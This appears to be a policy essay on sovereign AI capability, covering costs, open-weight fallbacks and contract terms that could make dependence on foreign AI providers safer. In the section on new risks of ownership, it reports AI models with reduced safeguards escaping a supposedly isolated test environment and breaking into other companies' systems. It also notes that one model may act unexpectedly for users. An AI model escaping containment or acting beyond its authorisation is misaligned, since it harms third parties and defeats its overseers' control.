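Military planners distinguish between what another state intends and what it is able to do, because intentions can change much faster than capabilities. The United States paused its intelligence sharing with Ukraine five days after a quarrel in the Oval Office, far less time than Ukraine would have needed to build its own satellite network.

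Britain once based its defense planning on other countries' intentions. In 1919 the government told its armed forces to assume that there would be no major war for ten years, and it kept renewing this assumption until 1932, seven years before war began. The assumption was sensible at first, but Britain lost shipyards and skilled workers while it was in force, and could not replace them as fast as German intentions changed. Historians disagree about how much of the damage came from the policy and how much from a shortage of money.

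The same reasoning applies to a friendly AI provider. If a national program takes five years to build and the provider has a 4% chance of becoming unreliable each year, the chance of that happening before the program is ready is about 18%. A state that waits for clear evidence that the provider has changed before it starts building will be unprotected for the full five years. The Strategist's *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian* (2026) makes a more modest case for preparing early, arguing that a second-best national model is the difference between a cutoff that "inconveniences you and one that incapacitates you".

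Worst-case planning on its own would justify almost any expense, because somebody can always imagine a worse case. It also works better for things that last than for AI models, which soon become outdated. A government preparing for a change in its provider's intentions should probably spend first on whatever takes longest to build and keeps its value, such as trained staff, electricity supply and secure data centers. It can download a recent open model when it needs one, if somebody is still publishing them.

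### Sagan's three models

Agencies that would run a national program also have an interest in getting one. In his 1996 article *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, the political scientist Scott Sagan described three explanations for nuclear programs that also apply to AI. In the security model, states build weapons to protect themselves from foreign threats. In the domestic politics model, scientists, military services and politicians push for weapons because they benefit from them, and they exaggerate foreign threats to win support. In the norms model, states build or reject weapons because of what the weapons symbolize, such as being a modern great power.

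Sagan applied the domestic politics model to India. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but India did not test a device until 1974. Scientists in India's atomic energy program had lobbied for a test, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved it at a time of serious trouble at home. The armed forces played almost no part, and India did not build an arsenal for years afterward. If fear of China had been the main reason, India would probably have tested sooner and followed up faster. Sagan thought prestige explained much of France's decision to build the bomb.

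For AI, the models lead to different expectations.

| Model | Why a state would want its own AI | What its program should look like |
|---|---|---|
| Security | It fears an attack or a cutoff | Spending changes with the threat and goes first to the systems most at risk |
| Domestic politics | Companies, agencies or politicians gain from it | The same projects continue under new justifications |
| Norms | People expect a serious country to have one | Officials prefer a visible national model even where an open foreign one works better |

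Running a drill would be good evidence that an agency really needs a national model. An agency that fears a cutoff has every reason to switch off its foreign model for a week and see whether it can work with the national one. An agency that mainly wants a bigger budget has reason to avoid the test, because the backup might fail, or a cheap one might work well enough. Security is also a more likely motive if the people who run military networks wrote the requirements than if the industry ministry did. Supporters' reactions to a cheaper solution would help too, since those who want protection should be pleased to get it for less.

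The evidence will rarely point to a single motive, because states usually have several at once, and Sagan did not claim that one model fits every case. Governments also publish their industrial plans and hide many of their military ones, so the public record will make a national AI effort look more commercial than it is.

### What governments said and did in 2026

Britain's largest announcement was the government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), worth about £1.1 billion, some of it private money. The plan consists mainly of £750 million for a supercomputer, £150 million for a venture capital fund, £120 million for hardware innovation and £80 million for skills. The supercomputer budget includes £400 million for specialized chips, some of which the government hopes to buy from British companies. The plan's stated goals are competitive British hardware companies, wide use of their technology,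 and a leading place for Britain in the industry.

Security is a small part of the plan, which includes £18 million for research on hardware security, less than 2% of the total, and a short passage on defense uses that require technology under national control. The supercomputer is for researchers, though a government could presumably take it over in an emergency.

The timing also fits the domestic politics model. The government published the plan on June 8, four days before the American order that cut off Anthropic's models, so the order cannot have caused it, but people later presented the plan as an answer to the cutoff. An article in the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* calls the cutoff "the entire case for sovereign AI in a single event" and says the announcements were about avoiding that position. Bristol is home to Isambard-AI, one of Britain's national supercomputers. SC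 Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan* later used the term "AI sovereignty" for a plan with the same sums. Still, dependence on American technology was already a reasonable worry before June.

Earlier documents also put growth first. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the technology secretary defined sovereign capability as having what Britain needs "to become a global leader in AI" (Kendall, 2025). Her examples included support for start-ups that might become "national AI champions". In July 2026 a committee of MPs asked the government to be clearer about what it wanted from technology sovereignty, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

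The government did start looking at need more directly. In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent study of the economic and security losses Britain would suffer if its consumers and businesses were cut off from frontier models, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026). Such a study could show which losses a national program would prevent, but the Cabinet Office ordered this one two months after the funding. Britain also has a plainly defensive project, a "national cyber shield" to find and repair software flaws automatically. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, called it "a generational endeavour", according to Capitol AI's *Britain's AI Reckoning*.

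British politicians gave different reasons for alarm after the cutoff. Al Carns, an MP, pointed to the hospitals, companies and researchers that had lost Fable 5, while the former security minister Tom Tugendhat said national security was now more about "code than cannons". Narayan stressed warfare in June. In July he told the MPs that Britain was not trying to spend large sums on a frontier language model. He treated buying access to the frontier as acceptable for defense, but said Britain would compromise its security if it neither bought access nor reached the frontier itself.

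France is the clearest case of a country seeking its own AI capability for defense reasons. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry signed an agreement with the French company Mistral to supply AI across the defense establishment, including the atomic energy commission and the navy's hydrographic office. According to The Strategist's article on an Australian model, the ministry insisted that everything run on French-controlled infrastructure and that no data leave French jurisdiction. These conditions address fears of being cut off or spied on, whether or not the model is the best available. The deal also helped a French company, and the government encouraged French institutions to buy from it.

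French politicians were less specific in June. The former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others could unplug it if they controlled the infrastructure. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, said much the same about nations that depend on others for technology. Both statements describe a real risk, but they also fit the norms model, in which a self-respecting country does not rely on others for something so important.

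Australia's defense minister, Richard Marles, was calmer. He described the export controls as "teething problems" and said Australia should "build some agency" in AI, according to the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney.

The European Union announced its own package on June 3, also before the cutoff. It includes a new law on semiconductors and another on cloud computing and AI, which aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. The European Commission is targeting €422 billion in total investment over a decade but has not settled where the money will come from. Nolan reports that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement, and that the competition economist Cristina Caffarra called the package "very feeble". The 10% figure may not be a sign of weakness, because if about a tenth of contracts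 involve highly sensitive systems, a government worried about security would protect those and buy the rest wherever it got the best service. The Commission's decision to leave enforcement to the member states is a worse sign, since some of them may not bother.

Most of the visible money in these announcements goes to industry, although the speeches emphasize security. The security need may still be real, but a state deciding whether to accept shared defenses should not use the size of these programs to measure it.

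### How self-reliance can weaken defense

Many experts think a strong preference for national AI would make a country less safe. The United States Studies Centre argues that Australia would waste its limited resources by trying to build frontier AI, and that getting the best models with the least delay does more for defense. It would prefer Australia to press for priority access for trusted allies. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), which summarizes Woodward and Rogoyski's paper, argues that a pound spent on basic security for critical infrastructure now buys more protection than a pound spent on training an advanced model, because attackers still mostly exploit unpatched systems and default passwords.

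A national program can also do harm after it succeeds. Once a government has paid for a model, officials will want agencies to use it, even though it may be worse than other models the agencies could have used. In the earlier illustration, a hosted frontier model stops 80% of serious attacks and a local one stops 60%. Agencies required to use only the national model would stop 60% every year, while agencies that used the hosted model and switched to the local one when access failed would stop about 79% on average. The Strategist's proposal that agencies with the most sensitive data run on an Australian-hosted model has this disadvantage, though it also keeps that data in Australia.

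Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology regulation, told Fortune that talk of a race helps the companies that build AI. She would prefer smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. The Tony Blair Institute's *AI isolationism would be a mistake* proposes that governments control a few critical systems directly, steer others through regulation and purchasing, and rely on foreign providers, on negotiated terms, for the rest. The institute has received large donations from Larry Ellison, a founder of the American cloud company Oracle, so opponents of self-reliance can also have backers with a commercial interest.

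These arguments are strongest against building a national frontier model, which few governments are seriously trying to do alone. They are much weaker against keeping a tested fallback, employing a good team of engineers or adopting a French-style rule about where military data may go.

### The security dilemma

A state's preparations can make it less safe if they frighten its neighbors, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. In his 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when other states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. States that only want to be safe may then arm against each other.

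AI for finding software flaws does badly on both counts. Finding a way into a network is getting easier, while repairs remain slow. And a rival that learns of a new computing cluster at a foreign cyber agency can't tell whether the agency is checking its own country's tax system for flaws or preparing to break into another country's. In his 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan adds that states also enter foreign networks defensively, to get early warning of attacks. A state that discovers such an intrusion can't tell that it is defensive, and has good reason to assume it is preparation for an attack.

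A government can try to show that its intentions are defensive by reporting the flaws it finds to the software's makers and by keeping cyber defense separate from intelligence work. France and Germany have separate civilian agencies for cyber defense, while Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. Neither step proves much. For example, a state that reports 95% of the flaws it finds may be keeping the 5% most useful for attacks.

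Shared defenses could ease the problem, since a state with no frontier AI of its own is less threatening to its rivals. But those rivals will also consider who supplies its defenses. If Japan defended its networks with American models, China might feel less threatened by Japan but more threatened by the United States.

The provider can become suspicious as well. A state that has accepted the bargain but keeps a large computing cluster and a team of skilled engineers may want only a fallback, or it may be preparing to build a frontier model after all. The provider can partly judge which from the hardware, because a state that relied mainly on chips designed only for inference could run a backup model but would find it much harder to train a new one. Britain's plan includes a £150 million commitment to buy inference chips, though for industrial reasons. The purpose of a state's engineers is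 harder to judge, because people who can test a frontier model properly also know a good deal about how to build one.

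## What a national AI capability costs and how much independence it gives

Engineers who can test a model and a modest cluster to run it on cost far less than frontier models and chip factories. A state can own some of these parts of a national AI capability and import the rest, and owning each one protects it against a different risk.

| Layer | Rough cost | Foreign dependence that remains | Risk it removes |
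|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Hundreds of billions of dollars over decades | Foreign memory and manufacturing machines | A chip embargo |
| Data centers | $38 billion per gigawatt | Imported chips, sometimes a foreign operator | Losing rented computers abroad |
| Frontier training | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Imported chips | Losing access to the best models |
| Inference | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips, usually a foreign model | A sudden cutoff of a hosted model |
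| Evaluation and staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Early access to foreign models | Being unable to judge or use the help |

### What each layer costs

Hardly any state could make its own AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI (2026), so even the United States depends on a foreign supplier. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States would cost more than $500 billion over 20 years. China has tried hardest to become independent, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Other countries will have to run their AI on imported chips for years.

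A one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, and faster chips soon make them outdated. Construction takes about two years. Most states need far less than a gigawatt for security work. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, which would cost a little over $40 million a year at Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million per megawatt for a very large site.

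A data center on national soil gives a state less control if a foreign company runs it. Amazon, for example, will operate Australia's A$2 billion computing platform for top secret data (Merchant, 2026, *Sovereignty through managed dependence*). The United States could press Amazon to restrict the service, and Australia has no other platform cleared for such data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 also lets American authorities demand data from American companies, which Chatham House says worries many governments.

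A frontier developer spends far more than the cost of its final training run. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. That is roughly a doubling every year, slower than the 3.5-fold annual growth since 2020 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this pays for experiments and answering customers' questions. A national program would have fewer customers but would still need the experiments.

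Training a model behind the frontier can be cheap. A group led by the South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters, on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips in about 73 days. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the run would have cost at most about $8 million, excluding staff and experiments. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that a state can't afford today may therefore need only an eighth as much computing in two years, though the frontier will have advanced by then.

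Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run open-weight or licensed models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Their other figures make this plausible. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run its open model Kimi K3. If a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 to 5 billion, 64 of them cost about $2 to 3 million. A government would need $100 to 160 million of hardware to run 50 copies at once.

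Evaluation is cheaper still. Merchant puts the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute at £66 million and that of its Australian counterpart at A$7.5 million. But the leading researchers a country might hire to build a frontier model can earn $5 to 8 million a year, so the British institute's entire budget would pay for between 11 and 18 of them.

### What national programs have bought

The United States still has most of the world's AI computing power. Five American companies held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI put China's share at 15% in May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* more recently put it at about 11%, but that estimate measures electrical power instead of performance, so China's share may not really have fallen. The same forecast puts Europe's share at about 5% in 2031.

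Governments have responded with many projects, most of them small. In its Sovereign AI Index, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, counted 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries as of June 2026, up from one in January 2023 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). Two-fifths of those countries had only one project each.

Investment is concentrated in far fewer countries than the projects are. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%. Outside that group, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals mix announced plans with money already spent, so they probably overstate actual investment.

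More than three-fifths of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partnerships include an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a country that builds data centers to escape American cloud companies only moves its dependence to another layer. The dependence does remain, but the country is more secure because losing its chip supply does harm more slowly than losing access to a hosted model. A provider can switch off a hosted model in an afternoon. If a chipmaker stops selling to the country, the chips already installed keep working, and it has perhaps a few years before its hardware is badly outdated.

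The Emirates have spent the most. This has given them better access to American AI, which may be worth the money, but they still depend on Washington. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate of $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024. The country has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. It also has an agreement with Washington for a five-gigawatt campus, in return for which it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud", a $3.54 billion project, keeps government data in the emirate, but the American company Oracle provides the service and it runs on Nvidia chips.

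The European Union wants to mobilize €200 billion for AI and build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Together they would have fewer chips than the 550,000 in Colossus 2, a single American data center. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. The gigafactories could run open models for every government in the Union, but they would be too small to match American companies in training new ones.

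Japan has a more limited aim. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as paying for selected national models and computers that it could fall back on, while staying part of international supply chains. India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country, and concentrates on Indian-language models for health care and education. Its national AI program has a budget of $1.1 billion, according to Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom*, while government platforms still run on Amazon's cloud. Neither country is trying to match the frontier on its own, so falling short of it would not mean that either program had failed.

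### Four ways to own a model

A state that wants more than rented access to AI models could try to build a frontier model alone, build one with other states, maintain a national model that trails the frontier, or run open-weight models on its own hardware.

| Option | Cost | Likely position | Compatible with giving up frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National frontier program | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Behind the frontier, for almost any state | No |
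| Joint frontier program | About $500 billion over four years | At the frontier after about two years, if it works | No |
| National model behind the frontier | Millions to billions of dollars | Months to years behind | Usually |
| Open-weight model on national hardware | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | About three to eight months behind | Yes |

As the last column shows, a state that accepts shared defenses can still run an open model and probably train a modest one. It gives up only the chance of a frontier program, so how much it loses depends on how valuable that chance is.

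Woodward and Rogoyski find no single country besides the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Mistral, the French company closest to being a European champion, raised $2 billion at a $14 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic spends $2 billion on computing in about 18 days. Merchant thinks Mistral and its Canadian counterpart Cohere are falling further behind and turning to business services instead.

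A joint program has better prospects. Leicht (2026) estimates in *The Moonshot* that a group of democracies would need to spend about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centers | 275–300 |
| Compensation for regions, industries and voters | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and borrowed computers at the start | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
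| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

Leicht calls these informed guesses. Epoch AI's figures allow a rough check of the largest. The program would need about 3 million chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts, which would cost $190 to 228 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. Leicht's figure is higher because an inexperienced buyer would pay more in a crowded market. The power needed would equal about a sixth of Britain's generating capacity, judging by the comparison in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. This demand is one reason to spread the sites over several countries.

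In the Oxford-led proposal for multinational development, Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about cost. They project that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. They think a partnership could get by with tens of billions of dollars by choosing its research carefully, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. By their count, 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to recruit many of these researchers.

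The two estimates differ mainly in what they include. The Oxford figures cover one training run and one cluster, but not staff, failed experiments or later generations of models. Leicht tries to count everything for four years, and considers the well-known low cost figures for Chinese models misleading because they leave out the work before the final run. Anthropic's spending on computing supports Leicht's estimate, since in 2026 it is already several times the $5.7 billion that the Oxford proposal projected for that year's leading cluster. If it grew fourfold again, one company would spend $160 billion a year on computing, and even Leicht's estimate might be too low.

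Money may be easier to find than chips. To compete with American AI companies, the program would have to buy millions of American chips, and Washington could block the sales. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold things the United States needs, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, but this would use up much of the members' bargaining power just to keep the project alive. The United States could also offer individual members a good deal for leaving. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join at all.

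Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the G7 countries other than the United States, together with allies such as Australia and South Korea, could afford the program, but that probably no treasury would agree to pay its share now. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, suggests that the same countries first pool their influence over chip supplies to bargain for access. If the coalition fell apart, they would learn that before spending $500 billion.

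Having computers spread across several countries is becoming less of an obstacle to training a model. In *Access is Not Safety*, Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe methods that let data centers in different countries train a model together. Nobody has yet shown that the newest methods work at the scale of the largest models. The methods also don't add computing power, and Europe has about a tenth as much as the United States.

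A joint program might still succeed and give its members something that no shared tool could. But a state deciding whether to join should discount that gain for the low probability of success. It would also need protection from someone else for at least the two years before the first frontier model was ready.

### Whether a model behind the frontier is worth having

A national model that is behind the frontier is much easier to build than a frontier model, but Merchant argues that it would not meet any strategic need. One Australian proposal, for government-owned "AI factories", would cost A$4.5 to 5 billion over five years. Merchant writes that the Australian model would be too weak to replace frontier models if the United States cut off access to them, and that importing would be cheaper if access stayed open.

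Leicht makes much the same argument and adds that followers need access to frontier models. They learn from using them, and sometimes train their own models on those models' answers. If the United States kept its best models secret, a follower would lose this help when its country most needed it to keep up. It could do all the research itself, but it would spend nearly as much as a frontier developer and still finish months later.

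Woodward and Rogoyski call a lagging model "a floor, not parity". They agree that it can't match an attacker using a frontier model, but think it can do a good deal of defensive work. Sorting activity logs, writing rules to detect intruders, deciding which fixes to install first and reviewing code often don't require the best model.

Much of this disagreement comes from imagining different cutoffs. Merchant and Leicht worry about a long closure during which secret American models pull far ahead. In that case, a lagging model would leave serious gaps, as GPT-5.6 Sol's failure against Britain's hardest test network suggests. The June 2026 cutoff, by contrast, lasted less than three weeks, and a ministry that lost its hosted model needed something to read that night's logs. A model several months old could do that, at least for familiar attacks like those Britain saw in the autumn.

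Merchant's argument about cost is stronger, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose each day without a hosted model costs a country A$10 million in extra damage, and a lagging model prevents three-quarters of it, saving A$7.5 million a day. An open-weight model that costs A$75 million a year to run then pays for itself once outages average 10 days a year. A national program that produces an equally good model for A$1 billion a year pays for itself only if outages average about 133 days a year.

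The argument is therefore much stronger against spending billions on a lagging model than against keeping a cheap one. Merchant accepts that models stored in Australia give some protection against a sudden cutoff, but objects mainly that they lose value without updates. Leicht also suggests in *Import Imperatives* that European allies could keep a company like Mistral as a joint fallback, as long as governments don't force people to use its models while better ones are available.

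A weak model can also be the right choice for a narrow task. Switzerland trained Apertus from scratch, and it is well behind the frontier. The canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and according to CNAS it does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. For a few million dollars, a state might get similar results by adapting a model to its own tax system or military records.

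### How dependable open-weight models are

An open model gives most of the benefit of a lagging national one at a fraction of the price, so it is the natural fallback for a state that relies on shared defenses. It has several weaknesses, most obviously the delay. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open model for cybersecurity, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed ones.

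Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so a state that refuses them for security reasons has to use models that are further behind the frontier. By Raschka's December estimates of general ability, the American model Ergo was 84 days further behind than the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. Many governments have accepted such a lag so far. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose which open model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama. Hardly any of these projects used Chinese models before 2025, but projects in six countries now use them.

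American models come with their own conditions. Abecassis and colleagues note that Llama's license prohibits most military uses. A defense ministry that ignored the license in an emergency would probably face no immediate consequence, but it could hardly base its defense plans on breaking the license.

Developers could also stop releasing new open models. *Fable in Shackles*, an essay from June 2026, argues that open models may soon be as close to the frontier as they will ever get. Training costs are rising, companies are making it harder to learn from their closed models, and developers that need revenue have less reason to give their best models away. The gap between open models and the frontier has mostly narrowed since, so the essay may have been premature, but all three pressures remain.

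Governments could also stop the supply. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports, so open releases could continue. But it would give Beijing a ready way to withhold a future model that it considered too useful to foreign militaries.

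The United States has also considered restricting Chinese open models. In July 2026, after reports of such plans, a group writing for 179 founders and companies asked the government to regulate the use of powerful models rather than their publication. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others then argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, argued the opposite case in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. All these companies had a financial interest in the outcome.

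An American restriction on a model could cut off a state that uses it through an American cloud company, but could not erase copies that other countries already held. Washington could also make chip sales conditional on avoiding Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the models and enough hardware to run them.

### New risks that come with ownership

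A state could own everything it needed and still be badly defended. A national model can miss flaws, and if every ministry uses the same model, they will all miss the same ones. A program that falls two years behind schedule leaves the country exposed for those two years, even if no foreign government has withdrawn access to its systems.

Building frontier models also creates risks that buying them avoids. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in what it believed was an isolated environment. The models escaped and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organizations' systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who removed the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. If two of the world's most experienced developers made such mistakes,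 a new national laboratory under pressure to catch up could easily make them too.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey draw a different lesson from these incidents. A state that only buys access has no influence over how developers train and test their models, while members of a joint program could insist on more caution. They admit that such a program would not automatically be safer. It would also add another competitor to the AI race, and one of the main reasons for offering shared defenses is to reduce the number of competitors.

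Running somebody else's model is safer, but a state still has to control what the model does. Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, and advises users to set explicit limits. A tax authority that let the model repair its software without such limits could lose its records, even if the model ran on national hardware and no attacker was involved.

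## Terms that could make shared defenses dependable

Most states can own only part of an AI capability, so they will still need a provider for the best tools. They can reduce the risk through managed dependence, which means relying on a provider while bargaining for terms that give the provider something to lose by withdrawing or make withdrawal unlikely. Good terms can also shorten delays and give the state some say over which threats the provider works on.

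### A deadline for delivery

The simplest remedy for lag is a promise to supply each new defensive model within a fixed time, such as 30 days, of its first use in the supplier's own country. The promise is useful only if it leaves time for repairs. If attackers catch up four months after that first use and repairs take three months, a 30-day limit leaves just enough time to finish them, while a 90-day limit leaves the state exposed for two months.

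The contract has to specify the date from which any delay in access is measured. A public launch is a poor starting point, because the provider's own agencies may have had the model for months. Merchant suggests that Australia instead ask for parity, meaning the same capability that the United States has at home, with timely access to new releases. An Australian power company can check parity fairly easily by comparing its model with the one its American counterpart uses, but parity with American intelligence agencies is harder to check. Parity also gives Australia no grounds for complaint if the White House withholds a model from everybody while attackers catch up.

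A provider could technically meet either promise by sending a weaker version of the model, or by allowing so few requests that the model is of little use. The contract therefore needs to specify tests the model must pass and a minimum amount of computing power.

### Models on the receiving state's soil

Belfield describes a partnership of allied countries that could securely transfer a frontier model to a licensed company or public agency in each member country. The company or agency would run the model for local users. This copy would keep working if the provider cut off access, and the state could use it against any threat without telling the provider. The model would still refuse whatever its developer trained it to refuse, unless the state had permission to retrain it.

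A local copy falls behind unless each new version is transferred too. Merchant calls transferred weights "a depreciating asset", and the lag of open-weight models gives a rough idea of how fast they depreciate. If open models take three to eight months to match the frontier, a copy that was at the frontier at the time of a cutoff will stay ahead of the free alternatives for about that long.

A copy on national soil may still depend on its provider. If it has to contact the provider's servers every week to renew its license, the provider can switch it off. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* describes this kind of control over updates, monitoring and permitted use after delivery. A state could test whether its copy works independently by disconnecting it from the outside world for a month.

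### Weights in escrow

A provider that won't hand over a working copy might agree to escrow, in which a third party holds an asset and releases it if a specified event occurs. Software buyers sometimes use escrow to get the source code if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI provider could deposit an encrypted copy of each new model's weights, and the third party would release the key if the provider cut off access.

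Nuclear energy offers a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to run one large reactor, for countries whose normal supply fails. The reserve gives them less reason to build enrichment plants of their own. In a similar reserve of AI models, the provider would have to deposit every new version, because a model loses much of its value within months, whereas uranium keeps for decades. A provider planning a cutoff could stop making those deposits.

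*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related idea, in which the United States would deposit assets and forfeit them if it used powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival. The paper identifies three difficulties: when the United States gets the assets back, how much it should deposit, and how to stop it from taking them back by force. When the deposit is returned matters less for model weights, since old ones can stay in escrow until they are worthless. Interference is still a serious problem, because the provider's government could forbid new deposits or pressure the third party holding the weights.

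Dividing the key among several trustees would help. Suppose any three of five trustees can release it, and each has a 20% chance of refusing when it should agree and a 2% chance of wrongly agreeing. If they decide independently, a justified release succeeds about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a single trustee, and the chance of a wrongful release falls from 2% to less than 0.01%. These figures no longer hold if one government can pressure all five trustees.

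The trustees also need a definition of a cutoff. If they had to wait for 30 days of lost service, the June 2026 controls would have ended before they could act, but if they could act after one day, a technical fault might trigger the release of a frontier model. The state also needs suitable hardware ready to run the model, or even a quick release would not help.

### Notice periods and export exemptions

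Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that contracts with AI companies include notice and a transition period wherever customers can get them. If a ministry takes six weeks to move to another model, 30 days' notice cuts its time without protection from 42 days to 12. But a company can't give notice of an order it has to obey immediately, so the promise of notice has to come from the company's government.

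Woodward and Rogoyski therefore also want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, consultation before they take effect, and exemptions for allies. An exemption for defenders would have been useful in June 2026. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, European bodies including the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO got access to Anthropic's restricted model on June 2 and lost it ten days later.

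The United States has exempted countries from other export controls. Under AUKUS, its defense pact with Australia and Britain, it certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own and so allowed defense trade without licenses. Merchant wants the same treatment for frontier models. Ata reports in *Major US boost for UAE* that the United Arab Emirates joined A:5, a group of countries that American export rules treat as trusted partners, in July 2026.

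Such exemptions can disappear quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration gave 18 close allies preferential treatment under a new system of AI export controls, and the Trump administration scrapped the system in May. An exemption in a treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to undo, but it wouldn't cover informal pressure, such as the September 2026 request that American companies keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute.

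A state also can't rely on rules it hasn't seen. As of October 2026, the United States had not published its framework for frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether the framework barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes similar uncertainty about the "trusted partner" program, which gives selected companies early access to models.

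### More than one provider

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organizations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different frontier powers, to keep an open-weight model as a fallback, and to practice switching to it regularly. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 also tells national security agencies in the United States, the main provider of frontier AI, to use diverse suppliers.

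The suppliers have to be independent enough that a single order or request can't affect them all. In June, customers who reached Anthropic's models through different cloud companies all lost access at the same time because the order applied to the developer. A second American developer would have helped them then, but not in September, when the White House made its request to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

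If two providers each have a 30% chance of failing in a crisis and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 9%. If half of each provider's risk comes from a government order that covers both, the chance is about 18%.

Adding a supplier from another frontier power would remove most of that shared risk, but in practice this means using both American and Chinese models. Merchant considers Chinese models unrealistic for Australia's most important uses. Chatham House warns that a state buying from several powers, especially for defense, may make all of them suspicious. A provider might also demand exclusivity, much as the Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American technology.

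Leicht distinguishes between rising prices, reduced supply and a complete cutoff. A second supplier helps most against rising prices. If computing power is short everywhere, every supplier may put its home customers first, and a state can't stockpile AI as it stockpiles oil.

### A joint list of threats

None of these terms requires a provider to look for the threats that matter most to the receiving state. The two governments could draw up a joint threat assessment, and the state could have a right to request a fixed amount of work from the provider every year. Suppose the provider can examine 1,000 programs a year, starting with the most widely used, and the state's tax software ranks 4,000th. The state would wait about four years for that software to be examined. A right to choose ten programs a year would let the state have it examined in the first year, and would use 1% of the provider's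 capacity.

Merchant proposes a similar arrangement for close allies. Australia would bring together the AI testing bodies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to evaluate the cyber risks of major open models and combine the results with secret intelligence about adversaries. This would give Australia a voice in the assessment but no power to order work from an American company.

A state that uses its right to request work reveals to the provider what it fears. The provider may also refuse work directed against another ally, or do the work badly. The state's own testers could catch careless work, but probably not deliberate omissions. A state would do better to protect its most sensitive systems with a local copy of the AI that it can direct itself.

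### Managed dependence in Merchant's plan

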